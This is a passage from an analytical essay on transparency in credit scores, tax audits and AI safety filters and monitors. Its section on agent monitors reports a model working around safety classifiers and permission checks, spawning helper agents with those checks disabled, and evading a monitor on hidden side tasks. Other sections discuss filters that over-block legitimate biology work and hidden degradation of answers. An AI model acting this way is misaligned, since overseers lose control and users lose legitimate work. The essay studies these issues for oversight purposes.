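- the informative value of the particular score
- which scores it calculated and who received them

A request triggers the duty, and the section does not mention a refused contract. That would answer much of Hubrig's objection that people can find out how a score was calculated only after it has harmed them. But the section is written as an exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions, so a credit bureau might still argue that it covers only scores that decide contracts, and courts may have to settle the question.

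They may also have to decide what "most strongly" and "informative value" mean, two phrases that the federal judges found too vague in the Dresden court's order. A statute can be less precise than an order that somebody has to enforce, but the vagueness would still matter for the imaginary 22-year-old with a clean record, a new credit card and a new bank account. Payment defaults can move a SCHUFA score by more points than either of the other two criteria, so they could top her list. Yet she already has all 264 points for her payment record, and her score is low because she is missing 150 points for her new card and account. A company could truthfully send her a list headed by payment defaults or one headed by the new card and account, but only the second would explain her low score.

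Section 37a also bans companies from basing these scores on people's age, sex, name, address, social media data or the payments in and out of their bank accounts, or on sensitive data such as health records. Companies must be able to show by a recognised statistical method that the data they do use are relevant. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, complained that an earlier draft failed to create legal certainty and singled out the absolute ban on address data. For example, it is not obvious whether the ban covers how long someone has lived at their address, which is one of the criteria in SCHUFA's new score.

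A ban makes inspection more important, because somebody has to check for proxies. SCHUFA's score gives the most points for a credit card that is at least 15 years old, which no 22-year-old can have. An inspector who searched the list of criteria for the word "age" would miss this proxy. She would need to compare scores across age groups and check whether the length of a credit history predicts defaults among people of the same age.

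People can also contest a decision based on a score, explain their side and have a human decide. The Bundestag committee expected about 20,000 such challenges a year across roughly a dozen companies, and allowed 15 minutes for each, at a total cost of about €170,000. Those 15 minutes include collecting the data and writing a reply, which leaves little time to discover that a score was wrong. For one year, companies must also keep the information needed to explain a score. Some used to delete it much sooner, but after a year it may still be impossible to reconstruct a customer's score.

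### Exceptions for fraud and security

According to the committee's report, section 37a does not cover other anti-fraud measures, such as online shops' automatic address checks. A customer whose order fails such a check cannot use the section to demand the weights, although she may have rights under the GDPR.

California's rules on automated decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs, include a broader exception. From 1 January 2027, companies that use software in place of human judgment for these decisions will have to explain the software's logic and the outcome to people who ask. They may leave out trade secrets and anything that would weaken their ability to detect security breaches, resist fraud or protect people's physical safety.

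The EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affected them. Systems that assess creditworthiness count as high-risk, but the Act exempts those that detect financial fraud. The right was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, on which the right depends. For systems such as those that assess creditworthiness, the delay could last until December 2027.

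It is reasonable to treat fraud differently, because the argument for secrecy is strongest for signals that an attacker can easily change, and fraud checks use many of them. But an honest customer whom a fraud system flags may lose her account and be suspected of a crime, so she needs an explanation at least as much as someone with a mediocre credit score.

The effect of the exception depends largely on who applies it. In California the company first decides what to leave out, and the customer cannot easily dispute that decision because she cannot see what is missing. Under the Court of Justice ruling, a company that relies on a trade secret must show the material to an official. Lawmakers could apply the same rule when a company withholds material to prevent fraud. The owner of the chatbot filter, for instance, could withhold the second detector's signs of disguise from a flagged student,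 but would have to show them to a regulator, who could check whether they were related to disguise.

The AI Act also provides for inspection of this kind. Regulators can examine a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can demand its source code only if other tests and documents have not been enough and they need the code to judge whether the system complies with the law. It makes sense to start with results and examine the design later, because many of the faults in Idaho, Houston and Rotterdam were visible without the code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

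### Racial disparities in American tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith, Hertz and colleagues, 2023) is the best evidence that outsiders can find a serious fault without publishing the formula behind it. The researchers used confidential records of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the tax year 2014. They found that the IRS, the American tax agency, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

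The IRS does not record people's race or use it to choose audits, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They then calculated the disparity in two ways. A simplified example shows why the answers differ. Suppose the true audit rate is 3 per cent for Black taxpayers and 1 per cent for others, a ratio of 3. The IRS would audit 26 of 1,000 people who are each 80 per cent likely to be Black, and 14 of 1,000 who are each 20 per cent likely to be Black.

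One method counts each person as partly Black and partly not. It gives these audit rates:

Black: (0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 14) / 1,000 = 2.36 per cent

others: (0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 14) / 1,000 = 1.64 per cent

The ratio is only 1.4 because the method mixes the two groups. The other method draws a straight line through the two audit rates, 2.6 and 1.4 per cent, and extends it to people who are certainly Black and people who are certainly not. In this example it correctly gives 3 and 1 per cent. But it can exaggerate the disparity if people with typically Black names or neighbourhoods face more audits for some other reason. The researchers argued that the true disparity probably lay between their two estimates.

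Much of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. To find out why, the researchers built and compared their own selection rules. A rule designed to find the most unpaid tax would not have selected Black claimants for audit more often than others. The disparity appeared when a rule was designed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits but not other unpaid tax. The people who set those goals made value choices, and taxpayers reading a list of signals and weights might never have noticed the effect on Black claimants.

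In May 2023 the head of the IRS told the Senate that the agency's early findings supported the study's conclusion. Later that year he announced that the agency would substantially cut audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and similar benefits. As far as anyone outside the agency can tell, tax cheats learned that there would be fewer of these audits but gained no new way to avoid an audit.

Most readers cannot check the study against the original records, but they can examine its method, and another team with permission to use the records could repeat it. The agency also had the records and could have contradicted any wrong findings. The weakness of such studies is that they depend on agencies giving researchers access, and an agency that expected embarrassing results might be less willing to do so.

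### A redacted assessment of Anthropic

By November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had studied internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessment was not about decision weights, but its readers were in much the same position as people who have to rely on an auditor's view of a secret score.

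In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

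The reason is plausible, since competitors would want details of successful research methods. METR also showed some independence by writing, in a separate review, that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

Readers therefore have fairly good grounds for believing that progress has accelerated, but weaker grounds for believing that it has doubled. If METR misread an internal measurement, or gave too much weight to one that happened to rise quickly, nobody outside the two organisations could find the mistake. In the tax study, by contrast, readers could see how the researchers turned names and addresses into an estimate and why they gave a range.

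### What makes a private inspection credible

An inspector's independence depends partly on who can end her access. Cofone and Strandburg see a problem with auditors whom the owner pays, and an unpaid evaluator who relies on the owner's invitation has a milder version of it. A regulator with a legal right to inspect needs no invitation, and the expert in CK's case answered to the court that made the appointment. An owner could imitate this independence by letting a regulator choose the auditor and by paying the fee in advance, so that it doesn't depend on the auditor's findings.

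Legal independence is not enough without skill and effort. The City of Vienna did not depend on Dun & Bradstreet, but it accepted an answer that an Austrian court had already found inadequate.

The scope of the inspection matters just as much. Suppose the chatbot filter badly misjudges 2 per cent of messages, most of them in Bengali. An auditor who draws 100 messages at random has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of these mistakes (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If the owner picks the 100 messages, it can make sure she finds none. She should be able to choose her own cases, run them through the version of the filter in use, and get enough outcome data to calculate error rates for different groups. Her report should also list what she asked for and did not get, and what she could not confirm, such as the scores that the teachers' expert in Houston failed to reproduce.

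She also needs the right to publish what she finds. The owner can reasonably check a draft for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to alter her conclusions or delay them indefinitely. Many findings can be published without disclosing the rule. The auditor of the imaginary housing office could leave out one signal's weight of 0.4 and still report that the signal penalises people whose names officials have transliterated in several ways, and that the office has agreed to replace it.

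If the owner insists on redactions, the inspector should state how much was removed, what kind of evidence it was and whether her conclusion depends on it. METR's readers at least know that they can't see most of the strongest evidence. If the inspector disagrees with a redaction, someone other than the owner should decide whether it stays, as an authority or court does with trade secrets under the GDPR.

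Two further steps would help with evidence as sensitive as Anthropic's. First, the owner could give the evidence to a second team that has not seen the first team's estimate. If both teams concluded that progress had roughly doubled, readers would have much better grounds for believing it. Second, the owner and the inspector could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report, as Kroll and colleagues describe for secret rules. Once the details had lost their commercial value, perhaps after two or three years, the owner could release the report for anyone to check against the commitment.

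Someone also has to act on the findings. The IRS reduced its audits after the tax study, but Idaho went years without replacing its budget formula after losing in court. A regulator can set a deadline and inspect again, while a private evaluator can usually only publicize her findings. This is another reason why the public has little more than the owner's word when an agreement lets the owner veto her report.

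## What developers disclose about safety filters and monitors on AI models

AI companies run real filters that work much like the imaginary chatbot filter in the earlier examples. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model to vetted partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public as Claude Fable 5. The two have the same parameters, but Fable 5 has more filters. Those filters largely determine what the public can use the model for, so people who rely on it have good reason to ask how the filters work.

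### From policy to verdict

A filter starts from a written policy. Anthropic calls the policy for its biology filter a constitution, a set of rules about what to block and allow. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote those rules after consulting experts, used them to produce new training data, and retrained its classifier. The classifier is a smaller AI system that decides whether the filter should act on a request.

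Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. First, a detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activity, the numbers its neural network produces as it processes a message. Suspicious traffic then goes to a separate language model, and the filter combines that model's output with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation.

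In a two-stage filter, a probe checks every message and a slower model reads only the small share that the probe flags. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are harmful. The probe flags 960 of these and 2 per cent of the harmless messages, or 19,980, so the slower model reads about 21,000 messages. It blocks 95 per cent of the harmful ones it receives (912) and 5 per cent of the harmless ones (999). If the owner published only the 95 per cent figure, readers would overrate the filter, which catches 91 per cent of harmful messages overall because the slower model never receives the 40 that the probe missed.

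The response to a flagged request depends on how someone is using Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus, answers instead, and the user gets a notice identifying the model that replied. When another company's software uses the model through an API (a software interface), the filter blocks the request by default and returns a reason with a category, though the company can choose to have Opus answer. In some other Claude products, Opus always answers flagged requests, and customers cannot change that.

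Few parts of such a system resemble the chatbot filter's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule that combines the two stages' verdicts might contain decision weights, and each stage needs some kind of threshold, but Anthropic's description of the system includes none of these numbers. The second model is a neural network, so disclosing its parameters would explain little. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum, as the chatbot filter does, but it may add up thousands of internal readings that have no names. Someone who learned that reading 2,317 had a weight of 0.04 would know a real decision weight but not what it meant.

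### Open classifiers and closed filters

Some developers publish whole classifiers. In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels messages safe or unsafe and names the category of any problem. In October 2025 OpenAI released two classifiers that anyone can download. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), whoever runs them supplies a policy, and the classifiers label content under that policy and show their full reasoning.

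| | Filters on Claude Fable | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Anthropic describes the categories and some of the boundaries | Whoever runs it writes the policy |
| Reason for one decision | A category | A label with the reasoning behind it |
| Error rates | Anthropic's own tests, and some by outsiders | OpenAI's tests, and anyone can run more |
| Action after a flag | Anthropic decides, with some choice for API customers | Whoever runs it decides |
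| Model parameters | Secret | Public |

The main benefit of an open classifier is that outsiders can test it. An auditor who suspects that it misjudges Bengali messages can run 10,000 of them through her own copy without asking permission. The classifier's written reasoning may give her a clue to why it made a mistake, though a model's stated reasoning does not always match what determined its answer.

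Reasoning can also make a classifier look more reliable than it is. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger classifier was right 46.3 per cent of the time on OpenAI's own test with several policies at once, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5, a much bigger model. Someone who read the classifier's careful explanation of a single verdict would probably expect much higher accuracy.

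A developer that publishes a classifier reveals only part of how it monitors its own products. OpenAI says it internally uses an approach similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, its open classifier, but a ChatGPT user would still need to know the policy, the other checks and what happens after content is flagged. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when good, explainable labels matter more than speed, which is often not the case in a live chat. For the moderation service that other businesses use to check text, OpenAI keeps the classifier's parameters secret. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as violence, so each business can set its own threshold.

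For closed filters, the public depends on the developer's own figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the cybersecurity filter caught essentially every harmful example in the company's test. It also reported that the filter blocked legitimate defensive work much less often than with Fable 5, but more often than with two other Claude models. A language model decided which sessions counted as defensive, so its mistakes would distort that result. Still, publishing the rates of both missed attacks and wrongly blocked work is good practice, because a filter can catch every attack by blocking everything.

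A comparison with an earlier model is less informative. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. That may help a customer choose between the two models, but a hospital deciding whether to use Astra at all would need to know how many of its nurses' questions the model will refuse.

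### Monitors on agents

Companies also monitor AI agents, which carry out long tasks and can do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic checks how its models behave when its own staff use them. It caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and a few in which the model started helper agents with those checks turned off. Such cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs. This figure includes only the cases that the monitor caught, so the true rate could be higher.

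Developers can estimate what a monitor misses by testing it on staged misbehaviour. In one test, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 attempt a hidden side task while a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 watched. The model succeeded undetected in 22 per cent of attempts when it answered directly and in 13.9 per cent when it could reason first. Anthropic disclosed which model did the monitoring and how often it failed, and both facts are more useful to readers than a list of weights would be. Overseen models may also learn from published descriptions of their monitors, because developers train models partly on internet text.

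OpenAI described its monitoring in more general terms before it released Astra. It said it had added monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorised activity. It also said later tests indicated that its existing safeguards would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Readers have to take the second claim on trust unless an outside tester has repeated those tests.

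### What outside testers get

Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test early versions of Mythos 5 in whatever ways the institute chose. The system card includes the institute's conclusions in the institute's own words. For example, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in six out of ten attempts. The institute also tested how well the cybersecurity filters held up. Other outside evaluators may receive versions with or without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so they can see both what the model can do and what the safeguards prevent.

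A tester can count a filter's failures from its results alone, as with the scores that courts and journalists investigated. She would need the filter's policy and the scores from each stage only to find out why it kept failing on one kind of request.

Filters make it harder for testers without special access to measure what a model can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's filters cut its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent for tasks that Fable 5 answered itself and 17.6 per cent for tasks that the filters diverted to Opus. The overall rate of 22.0 per cent implies that the filters diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks.

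The article argues that the filters have made it impossible to measure the model directly. The public cannot use the model without the filters, and a score with them on measures the filters as well as the model. Both scores are still useful, because a company that wants to buy Fable 5 should look at the one with the filters on, while a regulator worried about theft of the model should look at the one with them off. Testers can report the two separately only if they know which answers came from Opus.

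### ChatGPT's silent switches

In September 2025 ChatGPT users discovered that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. Many were paying subscribers who preferred GPT-4o, an older model, and they could not turn the switching off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user objected that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" while GPT-5 was answering. The user was willing to accept GPT-5 but wanted a choice, and claimed "the right to know who I'm talking to".

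According to The Decoder, OpenAI had announced part of this in a blog post earlier that month, where it described switching models in moments of "acute distress". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said the company was testing the system on any conversation that touched on sensitive and emotional topics. In his statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted, he said that the system judged each message separately, that a switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

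But users had to suspect a switch before they would ask about it. A user in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), another forum discussion, said that by October the desktop version had a small icon that revealed the switch when the cursor was over it, but he found no clear sign of a switch on a phone. He rejected OpenAI's explanation and thought the company was switching to save money. He claimed to have screenshots of switches on messages that were neither sensitive nor emotional.

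His suspicion may have been wrong, but he could not check it from a notice that named only the model. If the notice had also named the topic that triggered the switch, he could have compared it with his message and reported any mistake. OpenAI would have had to word such notices carefully, since a person in real distress might be hurt to learn that software had classified her as distressed.

These posts come from some of the angriest users, so they cannot show how most people felt. But they indicate that the objectors wanted notice, a reason and a choice of model. OpenAI could have provided the first two without revealing any weights or thresholds.

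### A safeguard that nobody could see

Anthropic made a similar mistake with Fable 5. The model had filters for biology and cybersecurity, and also a safeguard against people using it to develop rival models, which Anthropic feared would speed up AI development as a whole. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how the system would make Fable's answers worse, without telling the user, if a classifier detected such work. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

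In Bell and colleagues' terms, this was global transparency without local transparency. The safeguard's existence was public, but nobody could tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Although it affected only three requests in 10,000, disclosing it cast doubt on many other answers, because any researcher who got a poor answer about training a model had to wonder whether Fable had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered.

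*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run filters that notify users when they intervene, even if those filters were frustrating, but objected to the hidden filter. The research organisation Forethought argued that companies should give guarantees about how they intervene while a model is running, and take those guarantees as seriously as their published accounts of how the model should behave.

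Anthropic reversed its decision two days after the release. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so those have to be robust, which takes time. It could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and had expected very few false positives. The company called its choice of an invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

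Making the safeguard visible therefore has a drawback, which falls partly on people with harmless requests. Out of a million requests, the hidden safeguard would have affected about 300. If the visible one has to be broader and flags 900, another 600 people get an answer from a weaker model. But all 900 know this and can look for help elsewhere, whereas the original 300 might have spent weeks building on answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. The visible safeguard is better even though it interferes with three times as many requests.

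### Refusals with and without a reason

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, measured how people react to different kinds of refusal. They asked 480 people to put questions to a chatbot while imagining a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a question about recovering deleted messages from a phone might come from someone helping a relative or from someone who wanted to expose another person's private conversations. Participants saw answers that the researchers had prepared and rated each one. Adding the effects in the published regression to its baseline gives these averages on seven-point scales:

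| Response | Satisfaction | Seemed transparent | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Deliberately vague answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with a safer suggestion | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

When the chatbot gave a reason for refusing, people found the refusal much more transparent. They still did not get an answer, and their satisfaction rose only about half as much.

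The vague answer did better than any open refusal, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. It gave general information without useful details, and it was the only one of the four restricted responses that hid the restriction. Even so, participants rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal with a reason. They may have liked it because they did not realise what they were missing. Anthropic's safeguard was also hidden, and people were furious when they learned of it. A developer could keep most of the benefit by giving the general information and saying that it has left out the details.

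High user satisfaction is also a doubtful goal for a filter, because pleasing everyone would mean pleasing the people it is meant to stop. When the chatbot correctly refused people with malicious motives, they reacted more negatively than people with harmless motives whom it refused by mistake, although the participants were only playing a part.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasons still help when refusals are frequent. Each of the 599 participants rated answers to 18 questions, which included zero, two or four refusals, given either with or without a short reason. With two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, the increase was only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. A developer whose filter often blocks harmless questions should therefore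 start by reducing the mistakes, since a better message can't be expected to fix the problem.

In this experiment, the system refused to answer because it lacked knowledge, for reasons such as conflicting information. Safety refusals may feel more like accusations, so the result might not apply to them. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones. Refusals didn't make them think the system's other answers were more accurate. An owner who judged a filter by user ratings alone could reward a model for making things up.

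### Researchers on the wrong side of a filter

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic expected the filter to frustrate legitimate users, but thought the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Harmless and dangerous biology can be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

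Anthropic's average figures did not show how badly the filter affected biologists. Interconnects quotes the company as reporting that more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no switch to another model. Suppose that 3 per cent of sessions are about biology, and that the filter interrupts all of these but only 1 per cent of the rest. The overall rate would be about 4 per cent, so the company's statement would be true even though biologists could not use the model for their work. The figure also combines correct and mistaken switches, so it is not an error rate. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, was among those who complained.

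In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its rewritten rules had cut switches from Fable 5 to Opus on biology requests by about 85 per cent in its tests. People could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. It did not report how many harmful requests were missed before and after the change, which readers would need to know to judge whether safety had suffered.

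Anthropic has since opened a programme that gives vetted life scientists access to models with more permissive filters. This access helps a virologist more than any explanation of why the ordinary filter blocked her. Vetting also helps Anthropic tell honest applicants from attackers better than it could from the text of a single request. But independent researchers and students may find it harder to prove who they are and what they are working on, so they still depend on the ordinary filter and on whatever Anthropic discloses about it.

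### Disclosures that cost little

Developers should tell every user when a filter has acted, which model answered and which category of rule applied. Otherwise, users may blame themselves or trust an answer that the system has weakened. The ChatGPT and Fable episodes show how much distrust a missing notice can cause. Anthropic's concern about probing is legitimate, but the company already accepts that risk for biology and cybersecurity, where it considers misuse most dangerous. Knowing the category also helps businesses. A hospital, for example, could send 1,000 harmless questions through the API and count how many the biology filter blocks.

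Developers can usually describe their policies in some detail too. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it would let people look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source. Security researchers can plan their work around that. Anthropic also published a diagram showing that the biology filter has a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. A student whose question falls in that band can learn from the diagram that being blocked doesn't mean anyone suspects her of building a weapon. The diagram does not show where the band ends.

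Error rates would be more useful if developers broke them down by group, as Cofone and Strandburg recommend for other scores. For example, knowing that a filter blocks 4 per cent of nurses' questions would help a hospital and be of almost no use to an attacker. Figures for missed attacks need more care, because a detailed breakdown would show attackers where the filter is weakest. A developer could publish the overall rate and give the breakdown only to a government institute.

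The best reason to withhold a filter's exact weights, thresholds and scores for individual messages is that these details can help people defeat it. Most users would lose little, since a student whose message is flagged can use the category to explain what she meant but can't do much with a number like 0.5. Outside testers should still check that the filter would work if those numbers leaked, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

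Developers should also publish a dated record of changes to their filters. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 has a changelog, which records that the company replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible one. Outside testers can use such a record to identify which version they measured. A low science score from June, for example, may be a poor guide to the model people used after the biology filter changed in August.
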